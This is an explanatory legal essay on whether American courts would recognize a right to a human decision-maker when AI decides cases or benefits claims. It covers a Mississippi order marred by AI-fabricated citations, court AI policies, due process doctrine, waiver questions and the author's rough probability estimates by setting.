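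Judicial immunity depends on the kind of act a judge performed, not on whether the judge performed it properly. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court gave immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilization of a 15-year-old girl without telling her or holding a hearing. Nobody reads that case as a ruling that the girl received due process. Phillips could still have raised his objection elsewhere. Volokh explains in Reason that a litigant can appeal in state court, ask a higher court to issue an order to the judge, or file a disciplinary complaint.

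There was much better evidence of AI use in the Mississippi case. Judge Henry Wingate had blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and universities. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that his first order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The order also quoted phrases that do not appear in the law. Wingate replaced it with a backdated version that still cited a nonexistent case. He later said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft had been docketed by mistake.

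In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (October 2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's later injunction and ordered that the case go to a different judge. It relied on the fabrications and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the panel also found the case met both of the circuit's tests for reassignment. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law was constitutional.

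None of these grounds depends on a machine having decided the case, because a clerk who invented the same plaintiffs without software would have created the same problem. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored the governing law, but this was a jab at Wingate, not a finding that he had delegated his judgment. Mississippi would also have struggled to claim a right to a human decision, because the Supreme Court has held that a state is not a "person" under the Due Process Clause.

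At oral argument, one of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the result, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That question may matter more to future litigants. If courts adopted the judge's approach, a litigant who found invented material in a ruling would not have to prove that AI had decided her case, because the other side would have to show that the material made no difference.

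### Court policies on AI

Most federal judges surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) said they had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mainly for legal research and reviewing documents. About a third allow AI in their chambers. *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Thomsen) reports that nearly a quarter have no official policy.

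The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that its interim guidance cautions federal judges against delegating "core judicial functions", including decision-making, to AI. The guidance also recommends that judges verify AI output and consider whether to disclose that they used it. But the Administrative Office describes the guidance as suggestions, and each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

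State policies differ in whom they cover. New York's, issued in October 2025, applies to judges and other court staff (Ballard, in *A Code of Artificial Conduct*). The state's chief administrative judge said that AI is "not designed to replace human judgment" (quoted in PYMNTS). California's model policy applies to judges only for work other than adjudication, as California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) explains. A California court that adopts it can ban generative AI altogether, but the policy does not govern how judges decide cases.

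A litigant could cite these policies to show what judges think their job involves, but the policies alone would not let her reopen a case, and neither would Kerala's.

### What favors recognition

Judges are likely to be sympathetic to the idea that judging is a human job. In his 2023 year-end report, Chief Justice John Roberts predicted that human judges would be around for a while, and gave the example of a judge assessing whether a defendant's words at sentencing are sincere. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese thinks that Roberts came close to claiming a right to a human decision. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* places judicial authority "solely in judicial officers, not in AI systems". Judges who hold these views would decide whether the right exists, although the statements themselves are not law.

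The Constitution's text also supports the right in federal court. Article III gives the judicial power to courts whose judges "hold their Offices during good Behaviour" and receive a salary that Congress may not reduce. These protections are meant to stop politicians from threatening judges with dismissal or poverty. Neither makes sense for software, so it would be very hard to argue that a program could be an Article III judge. However, Article III does not govern state courts, and it allows agency officials without these protections to decide benefits claims.

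History matters most in criminal cases. There the Supreme Court usually applies the test from *Medina v. California* (1992) instead of *Mathews* balancing, and asks whether a procedure offends a principle of justice rooted in the nation's traditions. Every American criminal judge has been human, so a defendant would have a long tradition to cite. The prosecution could fairly reply that nobody chose this tradition, because there was no alternative. But a court would probably still hesitate to let a machine imprison someone just because the framers never thought to forbid it.

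The Court has also appealed to dignity when a person's life was at stake. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), it struck down mandatory death sentences, and the justices in the lead opinion objected that such sentences failed to treat defendants as "uniquely individual human beings". The case rests on the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and a language model could consider individual circumstances that North Carolina's law ignored. Still, the case suggests that judges will look beyond error rates when the punishment is severe enough.

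### What counts against it

For most agency decisions, a court would start with the *Mathews* test, under which courts defer to agencies. The test favors a machine that is cheaper than a human and at least as accurate. A right to a human judge would cost little at first because courts already employ judges, but a right to a human decision-maker in every benefits office could require thousands of new officials.

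The Court is also reluctant to create new rights when technology is changing. In *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009), a prisoner asked for access to DNA evidence to test at his own expense. The Court held, five to four, that due process gave him no freestanding right to it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, worried that a constitutional ruling would cut short the work of legislatures that were already responding to DNA testing. He could raise the same concern about AI. Although he defended human judges in his annual report, he might well vote against a constitutional right to a human decision-maker, at least outside the courts.

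Official rules may not arrive quickly either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal court officials are moving toward shelving a prominent effort to write rules for AI, partly because of disagreement over how to define AI. A Supreme Court justice might reasonably doubt that the Court could write a better definition in a constitutional opinion, which would be much harder to amend than a court rule.

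### How a court could avoid the question

American courts usually avoid deciding a constitutional question if they can resolve the case another way, and they prefer a narrow constitutional ruling to a broad one. Someone who challenges a machine decision will normally have several complaints, and the lack of a human decision-maker is likely to be the one a court least wants to decide.

| Ground for the ruling | What the court would hold | What the government could do next |
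|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter did not explain the refusal well enough to challenge it | Write a better letter and keep the machine |
| Secrecy | The claimant must be able to examine how the system works | Disclose more, or switch to a simpler system |
| Statute | The legislature gave the decision to a person | Ask the legislature to change the law |
| Error | The evidence does not support the decision | Decide the claim again, perhaps with the same machine |
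| Appointment, in federal agencies | Nobody lawfully appointed the program to an officer's job | Have an appointed official take responsibility for the decisions |

Garrett's argument about "black box" systems, set out by Duke Law, would let a court rule on notice and secrecy without deciding whether due process requires a human. A court could also rule on appointment, based on *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal agency's administrative law judges are officers of the United States, whom only certain officials may appoint. A program doing the same job would raise the question of how anyone could appoint it.

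Courts may find it easiest to rely on statutes and avoid the constitutional question. Federal law, for instance, requires an immigration judge to conduct most deportation proceedings and defines an immigration judge as an attorney appointed by the Attorney General. A court could rely on that definition to stop an automated deportation hearing. For disability benefits, Congress has told the Social Security Administration to make every reasonable effort to have a doctor or psychologist complete the medical part of an initial review.

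A contract can also entitle people to a human decision-maker. Guirguis mentions *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in which the plaintiffs allege that an insurer used AI to refuse care to elderly patients. According to the complaint, federal administrative law judges reverse about 90 percent of the refusals appealed to them. In 2025 a federal court in Minnesota let the contract claims go forward. The insurer had told patients in its own documents that doctors and clinical staff would make these decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that the company promised them human judgment, whether or not the Constitution guarantees it.

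Courts have also overturned human judges' rulings because they contained mistakes. A Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order that relied on fake cases, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. An agency that expects to lose can restore the claimant's benefits or offer her a hearing with an official, which may end the lawsuit before a judge rules.

Most of these outcomes would help the claimant, at least for a while, but they might not satisfy someone who objects to having a machine decide at all, for the reasons in the right-hand column of the table. An agency that loses several times may end up with an automated system that meets every legal requirement except the claimed right to a human decision-maker.

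### Agreeing to a machine decision

Even if courts recognized the right, people might be able to give it up. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private dispute resolution organization, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software analyzes the documents and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it, so the software does not decide alone. Due process does not generally apply to private arbitration, so two companies could probably agree to let software decide without a human. A court might still refuse to enforce the award if the arbitration statute assumes a human arbitrator.

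Consent is harder to evaluate when the government is a party. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), Pasquale imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month. In return, they let the state search their social media for signs that they can work, and let a machine end their benefits without appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce this bargain. He treats human judgment in all but trivial or routine cases as part of a core of due process that people cannot sell.

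The offer may be bad even in financial terms. Suppose a claimant receives $1,500 a month, and the arrangement raises her chance of wrongly losing a year's benefits by 2 percentage points. The extra $20 a month gives her $240 a year, but her expected loss is 2 percent of $18,000, or $360. She probably cannot know the risk, and if her rent is due she may sign anyway.

Pasquale finds some support in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that a government that creates a property right cannot exempt itself from the procedures due process requires for ending it. A state could try to get around *Loudermill* with a separate deal, such as guaranteeing health care with full appeal rights but providing transport to the clinic only to patients who accept automated decisions. Pasquale wants courts to resist such deals by applying the doctrine of unconstitutional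 conditions, which sometimes stops government from making people give up a right in exchange for a benefit.

He takes two reasons from the law professor Daniel Farber. One is that a person may not understand a bargain well enough for it to serve her interests, especially if the algorithm is secret. The other is that the bargain may harm other people. If most claimants accept a machine's decision, officials may start to suspect that the rest are hiding something, and software may even learn to treat a refusal as a sign of fraud. More people then give up the right to avoid suspicion, a process economists call unraveling.

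Pasquale's concern is reasonable, but American courts let people waive rights that are much better established than a right to a human decision-maker. Defendants give up jury trials in plea bargains, and Pasquale notes that several states let unions waive public employees' due process rights. In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed parties to consent to a final decision by a bankruptcy judge, who lacks Article III protections, if their consent was knowing and voluntary. The Court also considered it important that Article III judges still supervised the system.

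A court would therefore probably uphold a waiver by someone who already had a dispute, understood the choice and could have had a human decision without a long delay. It would be more likely to strike down Pasquale's $20 offer, because the claimant gives up every future appeal before she knows what she will need to dispute. A state could avoid this problem by letting people choose a machine for a fast first decision and still appeal to a person.

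### A possible demand for machines

Some people may not see giving up a human decision as a loss. Coglianese predicts that calls for a right to a human decision could eventually fade, and that people might instead claim a right to a machine's decision when it would be better. He notes in The Regulatory Review that eBay offers buyers and sellers an automated way to settle disputes, and that customers who have used it are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. Someone who has waited years for an agency hearing may also prefer a quick answer from software.

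The eBay comparison has limits because a benefits claimant who dislikes the result, unlike an eBay customer, cannot go elsewhere. Public opinion also has not clearly moved in the direction Coglianese predicts. In 2026 the president of the National Center for State Courts said that "we know the public is skeptical" about AI, as quoted in the State Justice Institute's *NCSC's National Leadership on AI in the Courts Draws Major Media Attention*. But attitudes can change, so the prediction is plausible for refunds, tax bills and similar disputes, though less plausible for a murder trial.

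*Mathews* could support the claim he describes. A claimant could argue that her state's officials decide 8 percent of cases wrongly, that available software would decide 3 percent wrongly at a lower cost, and that the state must therefore provide the software as a "substitute safeguard." Courts could reject this claim for many of the same reasons they could reject a right to a human decision-maker, including respect for the agency's choice of procedure. But a judge who had relied on error rates to deny people a human decision would be uncomfortable ignoring them when they favored software.

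### Estimates for each setting

The percentages below are rough judgments. They assume that the legislature has clearly authorized the machine, that it makes no more mistakes than officials do, that the affected person has not consented, and that the Supreme Court must decide the question. The last column covers a human who either makes the first decision or later reviews the case fully, including the facts. Limited review by a court does not count.

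| Setting | Chance the Court requires a person to decide first | Chance the Court requires a person at some stage |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | 97% | 99% |
| Criminal sentencing | 85% | 95% |
| Civil trial in federal court | 90% | 97% |
| Civil trial in state court | 55% | 80% |
| Deportation of someone living in the United States | 40% | 75% |
| Disability benefits | 5% | 60% |
| Routine fines and licenses | 2% | 25% |

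The estimates for criminal trials are high mainly because of the right to a jury. Judges usually decide sentences without one, so a defendant would rely more on due process and tradition. A state might argue that *North v. Russell* allows a machine to sentence first if a human judge can start again on request. The Court could accept that argument for a small fine, but probably not if the defendant had to go to prison while waiting for the human judge.

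Article III and the Seventh Amendment's jury right protect litigants in federal civil trials. Neither applies in state courts, where litigants would have to rely mostly on due process. The Supreme Court might let a state automate small claims but require a human judge for larger claims or child custody cases.

Courts have accepted very quick human decisions in deportation cases, even though deportation can separate someone from their family or return them to danger, which makes a human hearing seem essential. Pasquale describes *Albathani v. INS* (2003), in which a federal appeals court upheld a policy that let members of the immigration appeals board affirm rulings without writing an opinion. The member in that case had decided more than 50 cases that day, spending about ten minutes on each. A court that tolerates this may struggle to explain what a person adds. People caught soon after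 crossing the border would have a weaker claim than the table suggests, because the Supreme Court held in *DHS v. Thuraissigiam* (2020) that they are due only the procedures Congress provides.

For disability benefits, *Mathews* makes a right to have a human make the first decision very unlikely, but the claim to a human at the later hearing is stronger because Powell relied on that hearing. The claim is much weaker for a traffic-camera fine, since the facts are usually simple and the loss is small. A license that someone needs to earn a living, such as a doctor's, would be closer to disability benefits.

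The chance that the Supreme Court announces a general due process right to a human decision within ten years is probably below 5 percent. That would depend on a case in which the Court cannot avoid the question, which may not come for a long time. A lower court is much more likely to require a human decision-maker in one particular setting, with a chance of perhaps around 40 percent over the same period.

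### The case most likely to force an answer

Governments are also avoiding the question by keeping people involved, since a claimant whose case was reviewed by a person cannot easily complain that she was denied a human decision-maker. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states that uses AI to screen requests for certain treatments, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. A White House memorandum from April 2025 told federal agencies to offer people timely human review of high-impact AI decisions when appropriate.

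The test case will therefore probably come from a state that has removed people from the agency completely, and it would need to involve a program without federal money. Ruth Adams's unemployment claim would not be ideal, because federal law requires states to give claimants a fair hearing before an "impartial tribunal", and a court could decide the case by interpreting those words. Cash assistance funded entirely by a state would be a better candidate. Some of the plaintiffs in *Goldberg* received that kind of aid.

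Suppose such a state passes a law under which one AI system ends payments and another hears appeals. The state publishes both systems' instructions, and independent tests find that they make fewer mistakes than the officials they replaced. The first system decides to end a woman's payments because it concludes that she hid a partner's wages. She receives a clear letter and keeps her payments until the appeal. At the hearing before the second system, her landlord says the partner lives with her. She questions the landlord and explains that her partner only visits their son. The system accepts the landlord's account and gives its reasons. A state judge upholds the decision because the landlord's testimony is enough to support it, without deciding who told the truth.

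The plaintiff could not complain about notice, secrecy or delay, and the statute would favor the state. She would have had every protection listed in *Goldberg* except a human being who decided whether to believe her. If she sued on behalf of everyone in the program, the state could not easily end the case by restoring her payments. The state courts might still rule for her under their own constitution, which would normally keep the case out of the U.S. Supreme Court. If they ruled against her, the justices could decline to hear her appeal, as they do with most cases. But if they took it, they would have to decide whether a person must listen to her at the "hearing" that *Goldberg* requires.
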